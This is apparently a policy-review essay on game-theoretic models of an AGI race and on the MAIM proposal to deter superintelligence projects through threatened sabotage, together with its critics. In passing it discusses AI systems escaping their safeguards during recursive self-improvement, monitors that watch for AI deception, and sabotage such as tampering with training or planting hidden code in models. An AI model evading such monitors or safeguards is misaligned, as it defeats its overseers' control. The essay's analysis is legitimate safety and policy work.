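Deployment is worthwhile in itself, however, only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because states in it deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off as a result. If π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 600, the region runs from 12.5 to 162.5. A state whose AGI would be worth 100 expects −50 if it deploys and −120 if its rival does, so it deploys. Doubling D raises the upper end to 312.5 but leaves the lower end unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss without making them less likely to deploy.

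A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of aligning AGI at 80% and its rival's at 75%, it gains 0.05 × 600, or 30, by preventing the rival from going first. That gain alone exceeds the investment of 10, so the state would deploy AGI even if the AGI itself were worth nothing. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of AI companies who say they must lead because others would be less safe. Two rivals can both reason this way, though at least one must be wrong about being the more careful.

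Tan's result depends on leaving out the possibility that neither state deploys. The state in the example prefers −50 to −120, but it would get 0 if neither deployed, so each state would rather wait if it expected the other to wait. The suicide region is therefore a trust dilemma in which Tan assumes that trust has failed. Tan acknowledges this, explaining that Abraham and colleagues describe states deciding whether to start a race, while in this model the race has begun and the rival's acceleration is the default. Many people would say the same of the United States and China today, but diplomats want to know whether a rival can be persuaded to stop, and the model assumes that it will not.

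Preemption is a better defence of Tan's assumption than the claim that the race has begun. The value of AGI and the chance of aligning it may both rise over time, until even a state without a rival would benefit from deploying it. Each state can foresee that moment and would want to deploy just before the other, so both may keep moving their plans earlier until they deploy in the suicide region. Economists' models of preemption often work like this, but Tan compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves the best time to deploy for later research. If the argument is right, states would need an agreement that still holds once deployment looks attractive.

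Tan proposes two remedies. A regulator could make whoever deploys an uncertified AGI forfeit a deposit. Because only the leader would pay, this cost would not cancel out. The deposit would have to be 2D to delay deployment until the two states together could expect to gain. Tan concedes that no one could raise such a sum, though a smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, the winner could promise to share the prize with the rival, who would have to receive 48% of it in the example.

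Neither remedy suits a race between states. No regulator could demand a deposit from both the United States and China, and nobody could force a state that had just gained a decisive advantage to keep a promise to share the prize. The remedies make more sense for companies, which are subject to a government.

### Why the models disagree

Tan and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disagree about whether the AGI race resembles nuclear deterrence. Tan contrasts the two because, in the nuclear standoff, a state that refrains from attacking survives, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. The essay finds them closely analogous. Both use almost the same payoffs, but the essay compares building with a world in which nobody builds, while Tan compares it with a world in which the rival builds.

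| Model | If neither side races | Effect of a second racer on the danger | Effect of a worse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Not possible | Raises it, when teams do not know their capabilities | Teams take more care |
| Abraham and colleagues | One country still builds AGI, safely | None | Restraint can become stable, but so is racing |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Nobody builds superintelligence | None | Restraint can become stable, but so is racing |
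| Tan | Left out of the comparison | None | States deploy as early as before |

A second racer probably adds danger. Critics of racing usually argue that pressure from a rival makes developers cut corners, and a state without a rival has less reason to do so. The essay assumes that the first superintelligence decides the outcome, because it can stop any later one. In a reply to a reader, the author drops that assumption and notes that if the loser's system could also cause doom, both sides might prefer to hold back whatever the other did. Abraham and colleagues describe their model as mathematically neutral. It is neutral about the size of the costs and benefits, but its assumption that two reckless countries are no more dangerous than one favours racing.

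Tan's assumption is more plausible at the end of a race, when two states have nearly finished systems and only have to decide which one to switch on. By then the danger may depend very little on what either state does next. This is a reason to seek an agreement well before that point, and Tan's account of inspections supports doing so. A leader that learns through monitoring that its rival is years away has time to be careful, but a state that is behind and learns that its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

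The models also conflict on how much rivals should know about each other. Tan treats uncertainty about a rival's progress as a main cause of haste, much as Kuiken did when he argued for an American crash program. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance is the safest condition. Abraham and colleagues want states to share information so that each can see the other keeping its promises. These views are easier to reconcile if one separates knowing that a rival is complying, which builds trust, from knowing how close it is to success, which can lead states to rush. In practice, though, inspectors who count the chips in a data centre would learn something about both compliance and progress.

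The disagreement about a limited disaster matters more in practice. People who hope for a treaty sometimes expect a serious but survivable accident to frighten governments into signing one. This could work in the essay's model and in RAND's, because a government that came to fear a larger catastrophe might move from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma. Tan expects such a "warning shot" to have little effect, because D cancels out, or even to speed up the race if each side concludes that the other is the careless one. On Tan's account, the accident could still help if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable.

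### What the models cannot show

Nobody has calculated a real value for D, *c* or P(Doom), and the models include no method for doing so. A modeller can work out what follows if she sets the harm from a catastrophe at 600, but she has to get that figure from outside the model. The lab researchers whom Harris and Harris interviewed mostly put P(Doom) between 10% and 80%. By the essay's formula, the race is a trust dilemma at 10% only if doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. At 80%, it is a trust dilemma even if doom is only a third as bad as winning is good. These estimates are too far apart to show which game the two states are playing.

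The value of winning is just as uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the first state to build AGI may be less likely to gain a decisive advantage than it seems. If winning and losing were worth 50 and −50 in the illustration, instead of 100 and −100, racing would stop being the better choice against a restrained rival at a D of 200, and above 400 restraint would be better whatever the rival did. So a government may have good reason to hold back because it fears a catastrophe or because it doubts the value of winning.

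States act on their beliefs about these numbers, whether or not those beliefs are correct. The essay argues that cooperation with China should be possible because the heads of AI companies take the danger seriously, and notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more. But company heads don't decide what the United States or China does, and a payoff table can't show what presidents and generals think. Researchers can at least watch officials and analysts act out such decisions in crisis exercises.

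Most of the models also assume that both sides see the danger in the same way. Suppose one state puts the harm from a catastrophe at 600 and its rival puts it at 300. The rival will race whatever the other state does. If the more worried state knows this, it should race too, because its payoff is −180 if it races and −200 if it holds back. It should also race if it wrongly believes the rival is less worried. Convincing one government of the danger may therefore change nothing, unless that government comes to fear a catastrophe so much that it would hold back alone.

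## Mutual assured AI malfunction and how it is meant to work

In the game models, a state that fears a catastrophe but faces a rival that doesn't can either join the race or hold back and hope. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds a third option, sabotaging the rival's project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the company Scale AI. They expect great powers to threaten sabotage whenever a rival gets close to superintelligence, and they think these threats could discourage everyone from rushing to build it. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

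### Why a rival would want to stop the project

A state that builds a superintelligence may keep control of it and be able to dominate its rivals, or may lose control of it and endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, so they have reason to disable the project before the state finishes it.

If Chinese leaders thought American domination would be about as bad for them as an escaped superintelligence, they would want to stop an American project to build one whether its engineers had a 10% or a 90% chance of keeping control. Better safety work in the United States would therefore not reassure them. An American promise to use the system peacefully would not help much either, since a state with that much power could break it.

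The argument requires the system to be very powerful. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overwhelm its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but would leave their nuclear forces intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, perhaps by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher. These scenarios are speculative, but Hendrycks argued in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), that anyone who thinks a superintelligence would not be destabilizing has to bet that it would make no such breakthrough.

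The most likely route to this kind of power is an "intelligence recursion", the term *Superintelligence Strategy* uses for AI systems doing AI research without people. Suppose one system can do world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. A recursion at full speed is the fastest way to dominate other states, but *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that began one would probably lose control of it, because the systems would outgrow the safeguards.

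### The steps of escalation

The paper gives an example of an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly hostile actions that a state could take against a rival's AI project.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a lab's internal messages, spying on its staff and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly degrading training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
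| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats against targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think the first step, spying on AI projects, is easy because a single "zero-day" in the iPhone or the messaging service Slack could let a spy read most AI companies' messages. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. They suggest measuring the strength of deterrence by how many critical zero-days a state holds that could disable a major AI project.

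The proposal models covert sabotage on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Hackers or insiders could tamper with training so that the resulting AI is disappointingly weak. Training results are hard to predict, so the developers might never suspect an attack. Secrecy limits the diplomatic damage, but a state that never notices sabotage won't be deterred by it. Each side therefore has to know that the other is ready to attack, even if particular operations stay secret.

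Hendrycks and his co-authors consider missile strikes probably unnecessary, and he said in the interview that an attacker could just disable the surrounding power plant. On-site backup power may make this harder. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether American authorities could cut the power to an escaped AI system, notes that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that severed their grid connection. An attacker would have to disable the backup as well, or keep the main supply down until the backup ran out, so a brief, limited attack is less likely to work.

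A state could try to protect its project by burying the data centre. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would be difficult to cool and expand, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They also think it is unrealistic to keep out a superpower's spies. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and excluding them would drive talent abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security that would stop well-funded terrorists but not the most capable states.

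Harris and Harris gave nearly the opposite advice a month later. They wanted to shut China out of the American labs, whereas in a MAIM standoff China's access helps keep the peace. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a similar regime based on the threat of sabotage and points out that security at the main projects would have to keep the technology from terrorists while still letting rival states watch and sabotage each other.

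### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Threats of sabotage could start a war, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose several precautions. States would explain to each other what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a larger attack. They would improve their cyberweapons to rely less on missiles, and build large data centres far from cities to protect civilians.

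States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. A state that could shield itself from retaliation might have been tempted to strike first. Fortification might similarly tempt a state to race by shielding its AI project, and even a rumour of it could alarm rivals.

Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot. A state could threaten sabotage to demand access, and its rival would have reason to agree in order to avoid a mistaken attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections. They would read the code on site and report only whether the facility is building a forbidden kind of model, so inspections need not reveal how close a rival is to success. The paper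 acknowledges that the idea is speculative. It also mentions "joint off-switches", which would let states halt a project together, but doesn't explain how these would work.

None of these measures would restrain a terrorist group, which may not care about its own survival. This is one reason the paper pairs deterrence with tracking advanced chips and stopping smugglers.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

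The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues see AI beginning to repeat the history of nuclear weapons, in which one country sought a monopoly, its rival caught up, and both came to accept that a bid for total dominance would be disastrous. They present MAIM as a shared vulnerability that would exist alongside MAD and help preserve it, since a superintelligence might let its owner escape nuclear retaliation.

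MAIM differs from MAD in that a state attacks first, to prevent a project from succeeding, rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. MAIM could survive several acts of sabotage, and might even need a few for the threat to be believed, whereas MAD has failed if anyone ever carries out the threat. MAIM's threat is also smaller, because a state that ignores it stands to lose an expensive project rather than its cities, unless the conflict escalates.

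The paper also presents MAIM as a temporary standoff that is not meant to last for decades. *Against racing to AGI* says it probably could not last that long, because developers may eventually be able to work without the huge data centres that make good targets.

### Description or recommendation

The paper's abstract states that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between AI superpowers, but an appendix says only that it "may soon exist". In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said the paper described where the world might be later, and that China was probably not yet paying attention to the idea. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes MAIM as a proposed regime. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed published in Time for the paper's launch, advises the United States to make clear that any rival project aiming for superintelligence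 "will provoke retaliation".

These statements are easier to reconcile if the paper is read as combining a fact, a forecast and some advice. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, which is the fact. The forecast is that governments will threaten sabotage once they understand what superintelligence could do, and the advice is that they should do so openly and carefully. According to the paper, the standoff exists only when states "collectively recognize their strategic situation". If China had not yet thought about that situation, the condition was not met in March 2025, and the abstract's claim is too strong.

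Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and compare themselves to the analysts who studied MAD during the Cold War. Their wording seems to have become more careful. The launch post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, warned that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", while the April 2025 version says that states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". One reader of the post complained that the paper attempts a self-fulfilling prophecy by presenting what its authors want as inevitable. The complaint has some merit, since Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the timing was partly meant to ensure there was "something lying around" when officials began asking what to do. But such a prophecy can be useful if it is a good one, because deterrence depends on what governments believe.

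### The strategies the paper rejects

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their plan with three others. The hands-off strategy would leave AI developers unregulated, sell chips to anyone who can pay, and let companies publish the weights of their best models. Its supporters say that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI helps attackers more when it comes to biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure, so this strategy would arm terrorists.

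The second strategy is a voluntary moratorium, which would halt development either immediately or when tests reveal a dangerous ability such as hacking. The authors object that armed forces want exactly these abilities, that nobody could verify a halt, and that states will break a treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force. Yet MAIM is itself a kind of moratorium on starting a full-speed recursion, enforced by sabotage. To be stable, it also needs verification, so the second objection applies to both plans, though states have a stronger reason to let inspectors in under MAIM.

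The third strategy is to seek a monopoly, and the authors mainly criticize the congressional commission's call for a crash program. They extrapolate from the commission's short text to a compound in the American desert, where the government sends the nation's AI chips and its top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. They argue that satellites would easily spot such a project and that China could attack it, and would not wait to find out whether the Americans were about to dominate China or lose control of the AI.

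"Superintelligence Strategy" draws the possible outcomes of a U.S. superintelligence project as a tree. The project achieves its aim only if China does not sabotage it, the United States stays ahead, its researchers keep control of the AI's recursive self-improvement, and the result is a superweapon. The other branches end in escalation, American defeat or human extinction. The paper calls extreme escalation the typical outcome but gives no probabilities. The tree also omits the possibility that the United States stops its own project or that the two countries negotiate.

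Katzke and Futerman treated the danger of a Chinese attack as a reason to seek an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use that danger as a deterrent, by limiting the scale of any attack while ensuring that the fear of one never goes away.

### How much depends on loss of control

The paper names three ways in which people could lose control of AI, and gives each a different remedy.

| How people lose control | Proposed remedy |
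|---|---|
| A recursion outgrows its safeguards | Deterrence through MAIM |
| Someone deliberately releases a dangerous AI agent | Nonproliferation: tracking chips, guarding model weights, putting safeguards on public models |
| People come to depend on AI too much to overrule it | Competitiveness: AI forecasts that help people decide, and duties of loyalty and openness for AI systems |

The last remedy is hard to reconcile with the paper's other advice on competitiveness, which includes integrating AI into military command. *Superintelligence Strategy* recognises that officers may end up clicking "accept, accept, accept", as Danzig feared, and asks for explicit human approval of the most serious attacks. But a state that has to keep pace with its rivals' automated forces would find it hard to wait for that approval.

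Deterrence deals only with the recursion. States would want to stop a rival from building superintelligence even if they were sure the rival would keep control of it. According to the op-ed in Time, a Chinese breakthrough would threaten the United States whether or not Beijing could maintain control. But a state that feared only domination might not hold back itself. It could sabotage its rival's project while hurrying to finish its own, which is close to what Harris and Harris recommended.

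The numerical illustration used for the game models shows the difference. Suppose that each state sabotages any project the other starts, with a 60% chance of stopping it early enough to prevent both a victory and a catastrophe. For simplicity, neither the projects nor the attacks cost anything. In the first column of results, whoever builds a superintelligence always keeps control of it. In the other columns, the chances of a catastrophe are the same as before, and D is the harm a catastrophe would do to each state.

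| What happens | Average payoff if control is certain | If D = 200 | If D = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The state races alone | 40 | 16 | −16 |
| Only its rival races | −40 | −48 | −80 |
| Both race | 0 | −29 | −86 |

If control is certain or D is 200, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. The two states sabotage each other and keep racing, much as in Root's one-shot game. When D is 600, a state does better by holding back, even if its rival races. Without sabotage, the same two states were in a trust dilemma. So sabotage is most useful between states that already fear a catastrophe.

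MAIM could still work without that fear, but only if sabotage were very reliable or projects were very expensive. When control is certain, racing is worth 40 more than holding back, so a state would give up only if its project cost more than 40. That threshold would fall to 5 if sabotage succeeded 95% of the time. The illustration ignores retaliation, which would make sabotage less attractive in every column.

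The risk of losing control also affects which states would object to a project. An American ally might welcome a superintelligence that the United States controlled, but Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even allies would worry about a recursion that could escape. The risk also affects what deal could end the standoff. A state that feared only domination might settle for a share in directing the system, but one that feared an escape would also want a say in how fast the work proceeded.

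### AI research during the standoff

Under MAIM, companies would still improve and sell their models, and states would still compete in chips, robots and drones. But a state that handed AI research over entirely to AI systems would risk sabotage.

The paper distinguishes a recursion from research in which AI systems merely assist people. In practice the boundary could be hard to find. If AI systems did nearly all of a lab's work and people only approved the results, the lab would not be fully autonomous, but it might move almost as fast. According to the paper, thorough human review would limit the work to human speed. An inspector would therefore need to judge from outside how thorough the review is.

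Hendrycks and colleagues call a recursion project "currently ill-advised" but describe safeguards for anyone who attempts one. Developers would limit the systems' hacking skills, train them to be honest and to defer to people, and cut them off from outside networks. They would also use lie detectors and other AI systems to watch for deception. Because the systems would change so quickly, developers would have to research ways to improve the safeguards too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce the danger without removing it. They want to remove the pressure to hurry first, because the safeguards would also use computing power that a hurried developer would rather spend on progress.

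MAIM's proponents hope that AI will eventually make countries richer and relations between them friendlier. States could then let AI slowly develop more capable AI under multilateral supervision, after agreeing to share the benefits and to accept very little risk. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that this would come "much later on". MAIM is thus a way to postpone superintelligence until states can build it together.

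*Superintelligence Strategy* cites the physicist Arthur Compton's standard for acceptable risk. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton was willing to accept a chance of no more than three in a million. Hendrycks said in the interview that the chance of AI ending in catastrophe, or otherwise extremely badly, was perhaps 50%, down from 80% some years earlier. Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk because they had a well-tested theory of nuclear physics. AI has no such theory, as the paper observes, and nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of a recursion without risking disaster. The supervisors of a joint project therefore could not show that they had met Compton's standard, and the paper suggests no other basis for deciding when it would be safe to begin.

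## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

For MAIM to work, a state has to detect a dangerous project in time, judge that it has gone too far, damage it seriously and avoid a war over it. Critics question each of these steps. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), raised many of the objections in the month the proposal appeared, and other analysts soon extended them. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that September.

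Their general answer is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. They say states will spy on superintelligence projects and prepare to sabotage them anyway, so it's better to agree on some rules. That is a fair reply to the objection that MAIM would create the danger, but not to the objection that the threat wouldn't deter.

### Seeing a project in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China would struggle to follow each other's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which are harder to see. When DeepSeek surprised Washington in January 2025, its developers partly credited algorithms.

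A state could misjudge a rival's progress in two ways. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, the United States might think China was building a superintelligence and attack. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China would complete a superintelligence unopposed. Each side would also have reason to spread false information that understated its progress. A spy who can see enough to judge a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too, so the rival may not tolerate being watched.

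Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race. They cite projections that AI systems doing research on their own would need months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. They also expect inspections to supplement spying eventually. Arnold doubts that the inspection tools will exist before they are needed, and worries that a breakthrough could come too fast for spying or inspections to catch it.

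Evidence from late 2026 mostly supports Arnold. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computation used to train its models have typically been too high. He also attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. An analyst who looked only at released models would therefore underestimate these companies' capabilities, and one who relied on public estimates of training would overestimate how much computation a frontier model needs.

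Neither fact shows what a spy inside a lab would learn. Hendrycks and Khoja, whose argument depends on such spies, describe security at most labs as remarkably lax. But Arnold thinks Chinese labs are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, so the United States might have worse information than China when deciding whether to attack. Outsiders can't settle this part of the dispute because they don't know how much either country's spies can see.

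### Where to draw the line

Even a state with good spies has to decide what would justify an attack. David Abecassis examines this problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The essay gives only his own views. He lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which a state would respond: it must be impossible to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and rivals must be able to monitor it and to explain it clearly. The other four are that the threatening state must have the means to carry out its threat, it must have the will to do so, the threatened harm must outweigh the gain, and the other side must respond to costs and benefits.

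Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis objects that this comes very late, when a rival might have little time to respond. A lab could also approach it gradually, handing a little more of its research to AI each month, so no single step would seem to justify an attack. Even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training, for example by giving it better tools.

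Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can already see, such as a rival's ordinary data centres or even sites unrelated to AI. But that would be blackmail, and the rival would have strong reason to resist.

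Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. If two states still misunderstood each other, mild sabotage would make the position clear.

The example shows that a deterrent threat can leave its threshold vague. But everybody would notice a national blackout, whereas a lab can automate its research in private. A vague threshold is a much bigger problem when a rival can't tell how close the other side is to crossing it. The example also counts against MAIM, because a threat that protects the American power grid from cyberattack might protect American data centres too.

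Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of enough computing power to train a frontier model. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but the world would have to give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI. Better algorithms would also make this line less effective. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run would not have covered them, and a lower limit would cover many more companies. A cap on the total number of chips might stay effective for longer, since a lab also needs chips to run thousands of AI researchers at once.

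### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation if it succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could deny anyone a superintelligence. Developers monitor training closely and can restore a saved copy if somebody tampers with the model. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have.

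In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The attacker would also have to keep destroying new targets. If, for example, a country's stock of AI chips doubled every year and an attack destroyed 90% of it without affecting the supply of new chips, the stock would return to its old level in about 11 months. Two years after the attack, it would be only about four and a half months behind where it would otherwise have been.

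An attack on the supply of chips would do more lasting harm. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. This would not affect the chips a lab already has or what its researchers have learned. Delaney describes a cheaper option in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. China might plant hidden code in American models, or merely say that it had, and the United States might then be afraid to use its own AI for military purposes.

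If sabotage only delays a project, its deterrent effect depends on the size of the target's lead. A state three months ahead could lose the race if delayed by six months, while a state two years ahead would still win. MAIM therefore deters a state less the further ahead it is. If both sides delay each other equally, neither loses its place.

Rehman and colleagues make the simpler objection that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. If rivals threaten only the most dangerous methods, a state has reason to choose safer ones. If it protects its project instead, it has to spend money and effort that could have gone into research. And if it refuses inspections and ignores mild sabotage,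 its rivals learn that it is hostile and can consider "sober next steps".

The point about dangerous methods is a good answer to the RAND objection, because a state that avoids fully automated research keeps the rest of its AI industry and so loses less by giving way than Rehman and colleagues suppose. The "next steps" are harder to defend. If sabotage has failed by then, the remaining options are mostly larger attacks, and deterrence by denial has become deterrence by punishment. Abecassis predicted that MAIM would make this shift and that the risk of war would then be much greater.

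### Whether a strike would start a war

A state that threatens sabotage also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that in 2018 the United States officially left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. In that case they would not carry out their threat, and the Americans would have no reason to believe it.

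Doubts about visibility, delay and war reinforce one another. Suppose a state rates the harm of domination by a rival at 100 and the harm of a war at 300, and sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping the rival's project. If sabotage carries a 10% chance of war, its expected harm to the state is 30. It prevents an expected harm of 60 if the project would have led to domination, so the state should attack only if it is at least 50% sure that the project would have done so. If the chance of war is above 20%, the state should not attack even if it is certain. A secret cyberattack might carry a low enough risk of war to be worthwhile, but it is also the kind of attack most likely to cause only a delay.

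Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description better fits the bid for dominance, and sabotage would be self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this in time, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their ethical argument may be right, but a country whose data centres have been sabotaged is unlikely to be persuaded by it.

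The argument became more concrete in August 2026, when CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Stokes recommended that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026) reported this in the United States in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, and news of the proposal soon reached China.

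In a September 2026 column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hu Xijin, a retired journalist with a large online following, wrote that China should treat any such strike as a declaration of war. He wanted China to retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the United States, and suggested fitting an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether one of China's long-range missiles carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so it might mistake the limited retaliation Hu proposed for the start of a nuclear war.

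Hu holds no office, and he said his purpose was to make American hardliners afraid even to think of attacking. Still, his column shows how the threat of sabotage can itself be deterred. It also suggests that the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* might break down after a missile strike, because Hu would respond to an attack on a data centre by retaliating directly against the American mainland. According to Hu, Stokes acknowledged that strikes could draw the two countries into all-out war.

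Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The drones damaged the buildings and interrupted the power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. This weakens the argument that nobody would attack a civilian data centre, an act both IAPS essays had treated as far outside accepted behaviour. But Iran was responding to a military operation, not trying to stop a superintelligence, so the attack is weak evidence of what one nuclear power would do to another in peacetime.

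Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that escalation among rational states is "unavoidable" without cooperative measures. They also suggest that a country like Russia, with a weak AI program, might prefer a preventive war if it had no other way to disrupt its rivals' projects. MAIM's safety therefore depends on rivals agreeing in advance about what each step of escalation means. The United States and China would have to reach this agreement while each prepared to attack the other's most valuable industry.

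### Secrecy and haste

A state that fears sabotage may hide its project, spread it over many sites or try to finish before anyone attacks. Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence first might be able to prevent its rival from attacking, which would nullify the threat. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to success, and so has reason to attack first.

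Wildeford and Delaney outline how the United States could deliberately resist MAIM by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifying its data centres and making its progress hard for rivals to assess. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on their essay accepted that a state could find all of these measures attractive. The reader suggested that rivals could threaten to sabotage any large underground data centre, which would at least discourage the most visible kind of fortification.

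Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a hidden, heavily fortified race would be far more dangerous than MAIM, and that fortification would slow a project down. Both points seem right, but they don't show that a state would choose openness. A state can also speed up without fortifying, and the quickest way to finish before a rival attacks is to skip some of the safety work. A threat meant to prevent a reckless project could therefore make an existing project more reckless. Hendrycks and Khoja don't address this possibility directly. Their best answer would be that milder sabotage starts long before a final sprint is possible, but that again requires rivals to detect the project early.

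The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a broader argument against relying on deterrence. It rests on the same reasoning as Tan's "suicide region", where states race because they share the danger but not the prize. On this view, the threat of mutual destruction no longer deters anyone, and only changing the structure of the game could stop the race.

This is a strong objection to the hope that fear of catastrophe alone will make states careful. It is weaker against MAIM, because reliable sabotage would be such a change, taking the prize away from the state that raced for it. The Lowy argument also assumes, like Tan's, that the rival will deploy if the first state doesn't. MAIM is meant to make that assumption false, but whether it could depends on how well sabotage works.

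### An estimate of the odds

Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. The estimate starts with a chance of about 70% that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, there is a 60% chance that China will act and delay American development by at least six months. If that happens, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

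Delaney describes the 25% figure as the chance that MAIM will slow AI by six months or more. But by the essay's definitions, the first two steps already include a six-month delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. These estimates are one analyst's judgments, and there is no record of similar cases to check them against. They do make the disagreement clearer, since a reader who accepts most of MAIM's logic but thinks the United States would almost never back down would get a figure far below 25%.

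A low figure would not by itself make MAIM a bad policy. Delaney says the choice between MAIM and an unopposed American race depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers solve alignment, and whether a future shared with China is better or worse than one the United States dominates. The answer already affects how secure American labs should be. Someone who prefers MAIM should want them to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that China can see what they are doing, while someone who prefers the race should want them to reach it.

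### Accidents that nobody intends

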